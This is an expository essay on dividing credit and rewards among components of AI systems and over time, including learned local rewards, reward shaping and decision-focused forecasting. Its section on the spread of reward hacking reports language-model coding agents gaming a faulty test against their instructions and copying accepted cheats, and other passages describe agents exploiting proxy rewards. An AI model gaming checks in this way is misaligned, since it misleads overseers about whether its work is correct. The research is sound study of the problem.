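Economists had studied this problem in the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) presented it as a first step towards a broader theory of organisations, starting with a particularly simple kind. Radner describes two tasks for the theory: allocating decisions and information among the members, then finding efficient rules for making those decisions. Groves notes that the theory has no incentive problem to solve because it assumes no conflict of interest. Even so, members can get stuck before reaching their shared goal.

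Team theorists call a component-wise optimum *person-by-person optimal*. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, explain that every solution that is best for the team has this property, but a solution can have it without being best. A theorem of Radner's, as stated in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), shows that if the team's cost is convex and differentiable in the members' actions, and some technical conditions hold, a set of decision rules is the best possible when no small change to any one member's rule would improve it.

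If the cost is convex, as it also had to be for prices to work, G is like a hill with no separate lower peaks. If the hill is also smooth, a place that is level from north to south and from east to west must be the top. But on a sharp ridge, there can be places below the top where no step north, south, east or west leads higher. Suppose one workshop makes left shoes, another makes right shoes, and G is the number of pairs. If each makes 100 shoes a day, neither can raise G alone, even if both have spare capacity. The robots' task is worse because it has two separate peaks with nothing in between.

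Xu and colleagues also study cases where members' own costs differ from the team's, as when shippers all choose the cheapest route and congest it. They derive a condition under which every stable outcome is best for the team, and a bound on how far a stable outcome can be from the best when the condition fails. They then have a leader learn from past outcomes how the members respond, and adjust the members' objectives.

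Components can also escape a poor optimum by trying joint changes. In the basic search algorithm that Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari set out to improve, all components choose at the same time, each keeping its last action with a probability of 75% and otherwise trying a different one. The system adopts any new combination that raises G. The two robots at A would both try B in about one step out of 16. Ten robots that all had to move together would do so in about one step out of a million, so a larger team would need someone to plan the move.

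### Learning a reward for each part of an AI pipeline

A difference reward requires working out G with one component's action replaced. For the bar, a formula is enough. But many AI products are pipelines of language models, search tools and other programs. To find out how a different output from one part would affect the final answer, a designer has to run the rest of the pipeline again, and doing this for every change under consideration is slow and expensive.

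*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a *local reward function* for each component to predict how useful that component's output will be to the whole system. One of its pipelines answers questions that require facts from several documents. It has separate components for rewriting the question, extracting key information, retrieving passages, writing hints and writing the answer. Designers can adjust the number of passages that the retrieval component returns and the wording of the instructions to the other four. In other pipelines, they can also retrain a model or replace it with another.

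Let x be the input to component k, let y and y′ be two possible outputs, and let r<sub>k</sub> be the component's local reward. Wu and colleagues require *local–global alignment*, which means that

if r<sub>k</sub>(x, y) ≥ r<sub>k</sub>(x, y′), then E[G | y] ≥ E[G | y′].

The expectation E averages over what the later components might do with each output. This is close to Wolpert and Tumer's condition, except that only the later components' settings stay fixed, so those components can respond to the change.

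To train r<sub>k</sub>, Optimas runs the pipeline as far as component k and samples two outputs. It then runs the rest of the pipeline several times from each and labels the output with the higher average result y<sup>+</sup> and the other y<sup>−</sup>. The training loss for the pair is

−log σ(r<sub>k</sub>(x, y<sup>+</sup>) − r<sub>k</sub>(x, y<sup>−</sup>)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>).

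The loss is 0.13 if the local reward scores the better output 2 points above the worse one, and 2.13 if it scores the worse one 2 points higher. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the labels arise, the function with the lowest loss has the alignment property. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same input x, so adding an amount to the reward that depends only on x doesn't change the loss. In this respect, the learned reward resembles a difference reward, which is also G minus something the component can't affect.

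A local reward can go out of date, much as the best staircase changes with the floor plan. If the hint writer improves, a passage that used to be confusing may become useful, so the retriever's old reward is wrong. The answer writer also starts to receive hints unlike those its own reward was trained on. Optimas therefore repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a component at random.
2. It makes a limited change that raises the component's local reward, using a method that suits the component. For instructions, it tries several wordings, and for a trainable model it uses reinforcement learning.
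3. It runs the whole pipeline on a small set of held-out examples and keeps the change only if G rises.
4. If it keeps the change, it collects some new pairs of outputs and updates the local rewards.

Wu and colleagues tried this on five pipelines, with the following scores out of 100:

| Task | Before optimisation | Best other optimiser | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
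| Answering medical research questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Answering multi-document questions | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The Optimas paper reports an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best alternative. But for product recommendation and coding, the percentages in that average aren't measured against the highest competing score. Using the highest score in every case, and counting the original pipeline as a competitor, gives about 10.6%. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The recommendation test had only 99 users, and Optimas was right for three more of them than the original pipeline. Still, of the methods tried on all five pipelines, only Optimas improved every one, and it used about as many full runs as its main competitors.

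Given two outputs, the local rewards were higher for the one with the better overall result 78% of the time on average, but only 65% of the time for medical questions. A language model that judged the outputs after seeing 20 examples was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The check on G is important because the local rewards are wrong this often. But the check used only 20 examples, so one extra correct answer raises accuracy by five points, and a useless change will sometimes pass by luck.

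G was also a proxy in these tests. For multi-document questions, it measured the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct one, which penalises extra words. The answer writer's local reward learned to score short outputs higher, and the writer's optimised instructions limited their length. Short answers suit this measure, though a reader might have liked an explanation.

Optimas improves one component at a time, and Wu and colleagues prove only that it converges to a component-wise optimum, assuming among other things that each component always has a unique best setting. Optimas would leave the two robots at A, because the check on G would reject the first robot's move to B. A pipeline could get stuck in the same way if a more compact format for hints would improve the answers, but only once the answer writer had learned to read it. Changing only the hint writer or only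 the answer writer would make the answers worse.

### Credit among language-model agents

Designers face the same problem when they train language models to work as a team. If one model plans a solution, another carries it out, and the answer is wrong, the final score doesn't show which model caused the error. A common approach is to give every message in the run the same score. Another is to train a *critic*, a model that predicts how good each message is.

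Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that a conversation, unlike most physical situations, can be replayed. Their method, C3, goes back to the moment before a message, samples several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish from each one. It credits each alternative with its average result minus the average for the others. This is much like Tumer and Wolpert's idea of subtracting the average over a component's possible actions. C3's estimate is unbiased as long as the record contains everything that later agents rely on, including tool results and stored memories. If something outside the record has changed, such as a live website, the estimate may be biased.

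In a team of two, C3's ranking of the alternatives, based on four replays each, had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 new replays. The correlation for a critic trained on the same data was 0.29. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 replays had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was nearly as good as the comparison allowed. When Chen and colleagues used C3 to train the team, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a shared score and 69.3% for a critic. On easier school problems, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%.

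Replaying can take fewer messages than independent runs. C3 sampled two plans and four solutions to each, for a total of ten messages, while eight independent runs would take sixteen. But replaying helps little when a message hardly affects the result. In a chain of ten agents, the rankings of the first agent's alternatives from two halves of the replay data had a correlation of just 0.01. This was partly due to noise, but the variation in the alternatives' true value was also about 25 times smaller than in the team of two.

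Other methods remove an agent's message and measure how the result changes. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this to discourage free-riding, where an agent collects the team's reward without contributing much. The comparison takes little extra compute because it generates little or no extra text. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies agents that must decide whether to spend resources gathering information for the team. Its method replays the whole process with and without the query, in situations that look the same to the agent but differ in facts it can't see, and accounts for the resources the query uses.

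The drawback of removing a message is that the next agent reads something it would never normally see. Chen and colleagues prove that this shifts the credit for every alternative at that point by the same amount, however many replays are run. The alternatives are still ranked correctly, for the same reason that the default action doesn't affect a difference reward's ranking. But the size of the shift varies between agents, which distorts comparisons between them.

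In practice, removal can be worse than no correction. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains several agents that each cover one region and another that combines their findings into a report. Rewarding each regional agent by how much worse the report became without its findings was less effective than giving every agent the same reward. The combining agent wasn't used to missing findings and could partly make up for them, so the difference also depended on how well it compensated. Generating the second report without those findings also added noise. Subtracting a term makes a reward easier to learn from only if that term rises and falls with G closely enough to remove more noise than it adds.

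## When does rewarding a subgoal undermine the goal?

A long task may take hundreds of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, so designers often have to divide credit over time as well as among components. A component rewarded only at the end learns slowly, because that reward doesn't show which steps helped. Designers can address this by rewarding subgoals too. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call this *reward shaping*. One kind is provably harmless, but with other kinds a component may keep collecting the extra rewards and never finish the task.

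### Bonuses that cancel out

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that took it nearer to the goal.

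Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of positions that has the goal at one end. A program loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1. A program that repeats this for long enough earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

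Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid the problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference.

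Suppose the potential in the row of positions rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and γ is 1. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as without any bonus.

The same thing happens around any loop. Over three steps, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)] + [Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)] + [Φ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>2</sub>)] = Φ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>).

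Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. On a loop the first and last states are the same, so the bonuses add up to zero. With a discount, the total after T steps is γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), and the part that depends on where the agent ends up approaches zero as T grows. In the long run, the bonuses change every policy's total by the same amount, −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Difference rewards are safe for a similar reason, since they subtract something that the component's own action can't affect.

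Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

When a task ends and rewards aren't discounted, Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) stays in the total, so the potential has to be the same at every possible ending. Suppose a component earns a reward of 3 for finishing half a job and keeps that reward if it then gives up. This bonus isn't potential-based, because the formula requires taking the 3 back when the job ends.

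Subgoals can easily fit the formula. In one test Klassen describes, an agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Its potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags it has collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 20, picking up a flag raises the potential by 4, so the agent gets a bonus of 4. If it could also drop flags, it would lose 4 for each one it dropped, so dropping a flag and picking it up again would gain it nothing.

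Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with higher estimates for states with high potential. The bonuses therefore act as advice from the designer about where reward is likely to be. The ideal potential is the true long-run value of each state, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, but a rough guess can still speed up learning.

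Engineers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics had relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. This is probably fine when an engineer watches the robot learn to run, because the engineer will notice if it starts going in circles and adjust the reward.

### Paying an agent to stop halfway

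*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states in which even a slightly wrong bonus does as much damage as possible.

The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where it earns 0. The other two states are the *means*, where it earns −1 per step, and the *end*, where it earns M. In the common state and at the means, the agent chooses between staying and trying to move. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the means. Moving from the means always leads to the end, and the agent always returns from the end to the common state.

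With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one step at the means and one at the end. A round therefore averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, and no other policy does better. The paper's general formula, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), gives the same figure.

Now suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by using a proxy that gives a reward of 1, instead of −1, for each step at the means. Cycling through all three states earns a proxy reward of 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore goes to the means and stays there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

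A smaller reward would have the same result. If the proxy gives a reward of x at the means, staying there yields x per step and going round yields (x + 20)/102. Staying is better once x is more than 20/101, or about 0.2, only 1% of the reward for the end. Below that point, the proxy does no harm.

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing *reward*, which a state gives now, with *value*, which includes what the state leads to. In this example, the means has a reward of −1, but being there is worth about 18.6 more than being in the common state, because the reward of 20 is one step away. The agent stops moving on to the end when the proxy is roughly 6% value and 94% true reward. This threshold share of value is about 1/M + ε, so it shrinks as the end becomes more valuable and takes longer to reach again. They prove that however small the share of value in the proxy, the agent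 will stay at the means for some M and ε.

An environment is sensitive to this mistake if it has two properties:

- The agent can't visit its most rewarding states often.
- There are states with high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The example needs both properties. With ε = 0.5, for example, a full round takes four steps on average and earns a proxy reward of 5.25 per step, so the agent keeps moving even though the proxy gives it a reward of 1 for staying at the means.

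The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both properties. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a program played it with a reward function learned from people. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned function rewarded it for being about to succeed.

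Their more worrying example is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats patients who wash their hands obsessively by asking them to hold off for a minute, then for longer. If its reward comes from transcripts of good therapy, it may get credit for each short abstention. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step.

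Designers can reward the means without intending to. Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and be thinking of her health. A common way of learning rewards from choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within the stretches of behaviour they are shown. If they also consider what each stretch leads to, the method counts the future benefit as a present reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, the learned reward would be nearly as high for the means as for the end.

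The theorem about slight mixing covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. But the Montezuma's Revenge program got stuck in the way they describe, and the two properties they identify seem common. Many jobs have a valuable end that comes only once and earlier stages that a component could repeat.

The same information would have been harmless as a potential. Marklund and colleagues discuss a related result by Knox and others about an action's *advantage*, which is how far the action falls short of the best one available. On average, the advantage equals the true reward plus the change in value from one state to the next (less a constant, if the agent maximises its average reward). It is therefore a potential-based reward, and maximising it leads to the best policy. An agent can safely receive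 a bonus for reaching a subgoal if it loses the bonus on leaving, but not if it receives the bonus again for every step it stays. In practice, though, Knox and others found that agents did poorly in some environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### When the wrong reward helps

Marklund and colleagues' example seems to suggest that designers should keep means out of the reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, start from the opposite idea, that a designer may do best by giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own objective. In symbols, the *optimal reward problem* is to choose, from a set R of possible rewards,

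r* = arg max<sub>r ∈ R</sub> E[G | the agent pursues r].

The expectation is for the actual agent, with whatever limits it has on planning, memory and learning. An agent without such limits couldn't do better than by pursuing G itself, but a limited agent sometimes can. For example, a chess program that can't search as far ahead as checkmate plays better if it also values capturing pieces. Singh and colleagues' framework describes a similar case in evolution. Animals that learned only from their number of descendants would learn far too late, but hunger gives animals a useful signal several times a day.

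Both views can be right about the same environment. In the three-state example, an agent that looks only one step ahead never tries to leave the common state under the true rewards, because it sees only a 1% chance of losing 1. Its average reward is 0. If the designer gives it a reward of 1 for the means, trying to move looks slightly better than staying, so it tries. Once it reaches the means, it moves on, because staying gives 1 and moving on gives 20. The short-sighted agent therefore follows the best policy under the same proxy that leaves a far-sighted agent stuck.

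With one more step of foresight, the agent would never leave the means. Suppose it looks two steps ahead and makes a new plan after each step. At the means, it can move on now and earn 20 followed by 0, or stay for one step and then move on, earning 1 followed by 20. Waiting earns 21 in total instead of 20, so the agent waits. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it keeps waiting, each time planning to move on one step later.

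A third option is to keep the true rewards, add a bonus of 2 when the agent arrives at the means, and subtract 2 when it leaves. The table shows the average true reward per step in each case.

| How the agent plans | True reward | Proxy paying 1 per step at the means | True reward plus 2 on arriving at the means, minus 2 on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Two steps ahead, replanning each time | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |
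| For the long run | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |

The guarantee of Ng and colleagues for bonuses that cancel applies only to agents that find the best policy for their rewards. Suppose the designer took back the bonus of 2 one step later, when the agent returned from the end to the common state. The bonus would still be potential-based, and the long-run planner would still behave well. But the agent that looks two steps ahead would now calculate 18 for moving on at once and 19 for waiting, so it would stay at the means forever.

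Rewarding a subgoal can therefore correct a particular weakness in a component, but the reward may become harmful when the weakness goes away. This is another example of Garrabrant's point about robustness to scale. A team that gives a component a better planner should retest the component's old reward, even if that reward has worked for years. Testing it requires some way to measure G, which a designer also needs to solve the optimal reward problem.

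The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew a related distinction in work on agents that divide tasks into subtasks. A solution is *recursively optimal* if each subtask is done as well as possible, given how the subtasks below it behave. It is *hierarchically optimal* if the whole solution is the best that the division into subtasks allows. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach a charger. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the charger, while the far door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the charger. If the first subtask is to leave the room as quickly as possible, the recursively optimal solution uses the near door and takes 13 steps, while the hierarchically optimal solution uses the far door and takes 9.

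The robot would choose the far door if the subtask also penalized it 10 for ending at the near door and 4 for ending at the far one. But those penalties are right for only one charger location. A robot that learns only the quickest way out can reuse the skill wherever it is going next, and for many designers that will be worth a few extra steps.

### Rewards for steps in an argument

Developers of language models face this choice when they train a model to solve problems by writing out its reasoning. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. A *process reward* scores each step of the reasoning, usually with a second model trained to recognise good steps.

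DeepSeek tried process rewards for its reasoning model R1 but decided against them, and explained why in its January 2025 report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. A model that scores the steps is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates training. DeepSeek did find such scores useful for ranking finished answers, but it trained R1's reasoning mainly with simple rules that checked the final result.

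Even a perfect judge of steps could create a bad incentive if the rewards are simply added up. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each correct step earns 0.1. A correct ten-step solution earns 2, but forty true, pointless statements with no answer earn 4. This rewards the model for padding, much as the bicycle program was rewarded for riding in circles.

The bonuses would cancel if each step's reward equaled the change it made to the estimated chance of a right answer. A step that raised the chance from 30% to 60% would earn 0.3, restating the problem would earn nothing, and a mistake that cut the chance from 60% to 10% would lose 0.5. If the actual result replaces the estimate at the end, the rewards add up to the result minus the starting estimate, however long the answer is. The C3 method for teams of language models takes a similar approach to crediting messages, replaying the conversation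 to see how each alternative turns out.

This works only if the training method credits each step with the rewards that come after it as well as its own. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for a step that the estimator overrates, even though the final result later cancels the gain. The bonuses have no effect if the training method gives every step in an answer the same total score and compares that total with those of other answers to the same problem, because they change every total by the same amount.

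*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) proposes verifiable process rewards for training agents, at several levels of a task. Verification should make it harder for a model to get credit for false steps, which was one of DeepSeek's worries. A true but useless step could still pass, so designers also have to make sure that a model can't earn more reward by adding such steps.

### Paying an orchestrator to delegate

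Some developers reward subgoals only early in training. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot AI released in early 2026, can divide a job among as many as 100 sub-agents working in parallel. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the team trained only the *orchestrator*, the part that decides what to delegate, during this stage and kept the sub-agents fixed, partly because the final result alone doesn't show which sub-agents did well.

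The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

r = r<sub>perf</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>r<sub>finish</sub>.

The main part of the reward, r<sub>perf</sub>, measures how well the system did the task. An orchestrator that learns from this alone may settle into doing everything itself, which Kimi Team calls "serial collapse". This resembles the problem of the two robots at site A, because delegating badly is worse than not delegating, and the orchestrator has to delegate badly for a while before delegation improves its results. The team therefore added r<sub>parallel</sub>, which rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents.

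That creates an incentive to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r<sub>finish</sub> rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The orchestrator could presumably still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks. The final safeguard is to reduce λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the task.

Kimi Team also limited the number of *critical steps*, a measure of elapsed time. For each stage of a job, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator uses one step to split 30 steps of searching equally among three sub-agents, the job takes 11 critical steps. If one sub-agent gets 28 of the steps and the others get one each, it takes 29. Adding ten idle sub-agents changes neither total, so the orchestrator neither gains nor loses on this measure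 by creating them.

On wide searches for many items, the system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which is lower when the system misses items or returns wrong ones, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Parallel work and accuracy both kept rising during training. This suggests that delegation was useful for the task itself, though the results don't show how much of the gain came from the bonuses or from phasing them out.

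*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls this the clearest published example of such a design. But it notes that Moonshot hasn't released enough detail about the training method, the data and the effect of each ingredient for anyone else to reproduce it. The survey describes r<sub>parallel</sub> as a reward for real gains in speed, whereas Kimi Team describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents, which an orchestrator can do without saving any time.

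Phasing out a bonus gives a weaker guarantee than making it cancel out. Once the bonuses are gone, training should gradually remove any habit that hurts the result, but a habit that only wastes computing power could survive because r<sub>perf</sub> doesn't obviously penalise it. *E³-Orch* (2026) addresses this by including the cost of running the sub-agents in the orchestrator's objective. It also rewards "completeness", meaning that plans are well formed and executable. The user cares about cost directly, but completeness is only a means, since an orchestrator can produce a well-formed, executable plan that doesn't solve the problem.

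### How one accepted cheat leads to others

Phasing out bonuses helps only if the check on the final result is sound. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied groups of AI agents working with an unsound check. Its 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem for which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to write special code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. Passing the tests was supposed to show that the code worked, but here only incorrect code could pass them all.

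When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence that only the teams received, which said the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team agents didn't receive it, 4 of 68 did. No one was training or rewarding these agents, so being told what the system would accept was enough to change what many of them aimed for.

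After the first round, agents could read their teammates' code, with labels showing what the system had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but gpt-5.6-terra's only from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

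Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and there is good evidence for this. In one experiment, copying of the same code fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent. But 68% is still very high, so permission can't be the whole explanation. The cheat also shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

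The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, with one planted cheater per network and no labels. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

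These experiments probably exaggerate how often agents would cheat in ordinary work, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. But they do show that testing a component alone can be misleading about how it will behave in a system. The same model with the same instructions rarely cheated when working alone, but almost always cheated after seeing that a teammate had got away with it.

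Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record, so that other agents can't learn the method, might also help, but nobody has tested that.

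## Should the component that forms beliefs aim at truth or at the system's goal?

A label that marks work as accepted is useful only if it is true, because other agents act on it. Many systems have a component whose only job is to supply information for others to act on. In a delivery firm's software, for example, one component may forecast travel times while another uses the forecasts to choose a route. The firm wants fast deliveries, and accurate forecasts are only a means to them, even though accuracy seems the obvious objective for the forecaster.

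Suppose a van can take either of two roads, one that takes 10 minutes and another that takes 11. With forecasts of 12 and 11.5 minutes, which are off by 2 minutes and half a minute, the van takes the slower road. With forecasts of 5 and 20, which are off by 5 and 9 minutes, it takes the faster one. The forecasts that lead to the slower road are more accurate by squared error, a common measure of accuracy, with a total about 25 times smaller (4.25 against 106).

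Accurate forecasts still limit how much time a bad decision can lose. When a van chooses between two roads, it can't lose more time than the sum of the two forecast errors, so the forecasts of 12 and 11.5 minutes could have made it lose at most 2.5 minutes. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a general version of this limit. Perfect forecasts therefore lead to perfect decisions in problems like this one, but reducing the error doesn't always improve the decision.

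### Training a forecaster on its decisions

The usual approach is to train a forecaster for accuracy and then pass its forecasts to a separate program that looks for the best decision. *Decision-focused learning* instead trains the forecaster on the quality of the decisions its forecasts lead to.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure that quality by *regret*, the extra cost of deciding by the forecast instead of by the truth. Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the forecast, and w*(ĉ) the decision that would be best if the forecast were right. The regret is

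c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c),

where the dot means adding up the costs of whatever the decision uses. Forecasts of 12 and 11.5 have a regret of 11 − 10 = 1 minute, and forecasts of 5 and 20 have none.

Regret is hard to train on because most small changes in a forecast don't change the decision. If the forecaster lowers its forecast from 12 to 11.9, the van still takes the wrong road and the regret is still 1. It jumps to 0 when the forecast drops below 11.5. Most training methods improve a model in small steps by following a slope, but regret is flat almost everywhere.

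Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+:

max<sub>w</sub> [c·w − 2ĉ·w] + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c),

where the maximum is over all the available decisions. To derive it, they subtract a multiple of the chosen decision's forecast cost from the regret and add it back, which changes nothing. They then take the maximum over every decision instead of only those that look best under the forecast, and set the multiple to 2. Finally, they replace the forecast cost of the decision that looks best with the forecast cost of the one that really is best. None of these steps can lower the total, so SPO+ is never less than the regret.

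For the two roads, the formula simplifies to max(0, 1 + 2(ĉ<sub>1</sub> − ĉ<sub>2</sub>)). Forecasts of 12 and 11.5 score 2, and reducing the 12 to 11.9 lowers the score to 1.8, so gradient-based training can now reduce the score. The score reaches zero once the forecast for the faster road is at least half a minute below the other, however wrong both forecasts are.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that a forecaster that minimises average SPO+ loss also minimises average regret, if the distribution of costs is continuous and symmetric about its mean. This result assumes full knowledge of the distribution. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) shows that training on a finite sample also gives, with high probability, regret close to the lowest achievable.

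The 2017 paper illustrates this kind of training with 20 observations of two roads, whose costs follow curves, and a forecaster that can only fit straight lines. The lines that minimise squared error stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the forecaster picks the wrong road over a wide range of conditions. When it is trained to minimise regret instead, its lines look nothing like the data, but they cross in the right place and it picks the right road every time. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so some error is unavoidable, and training on decisions moves the errors to where they don't change which road is picked.

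### When aiming for accuracy gives better decisions

If a forecaster can represent the truth, reducing some of its errors doesn't require accepting others. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that training such a forecaster for accuracy can then lead to good decisions with less data than training it directly for good decisions.

Their simplest example is a yes-or-no decision that depends on whether an average cost is above or below zero. This average rises in a straight line with a variable the forecaster can observe, and only the height of the line is unknown. With n observations, regret falls in proportion to 1/n under accuracy training and roughly to n<sup>−2/3</sup> under training on decisions. Eight times as much data therefore cuts regret to an eighth under accuracy training, but only to about a quarter under training on decisions. The difference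 arises because accuracy training uses the size of every cost. Two lines that cross zero between the same neighbouring observations lead to the same decisions on the data, so training on decisions can't distinguish between them.

Hu and colleagues also simulated trips across a grid of 40 streets, with costs that depended on five observable features through a complicated formula. They trained the decision-focused forecasters with SPO+ because training on regret itself was impractical. Accuracy training did better than SPO+ when the model contained the right formula. It also did better with a flexible model that could approximate the formula, and its results were almost as good as with the right formula. SPO+ did better when the model was linear and couldn't fit the costs, though its decisions could still be poor.

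Liu's tutorial makes the same distinction between models that can represent the truth and models that can't. It lists work by Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues among the studies of how much more slowly decision-focused methods learn when the model can represent the truth. So the system's goal is most useful to a forecaster that is bound to make mistakes, because it shows which mistakes do little harm.

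Published comparisons often use forecasters of that kind. Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, trained linear models on three problems. Two had simulated costs that no linear model could fit. The third, a *knapsack* problem of choosing the most valuable items within set limits, used real Californian house prices. Their method, LAVA, checks whether the best decision beats its nearest alternatives under the forecast, so it doesn't have to solve the whole decision problem again at every training step. The table gives regret as a share of the total.

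| Problem | Accuracy training | SPO+ | LAVA | Time to train SPO+ | Time to train LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
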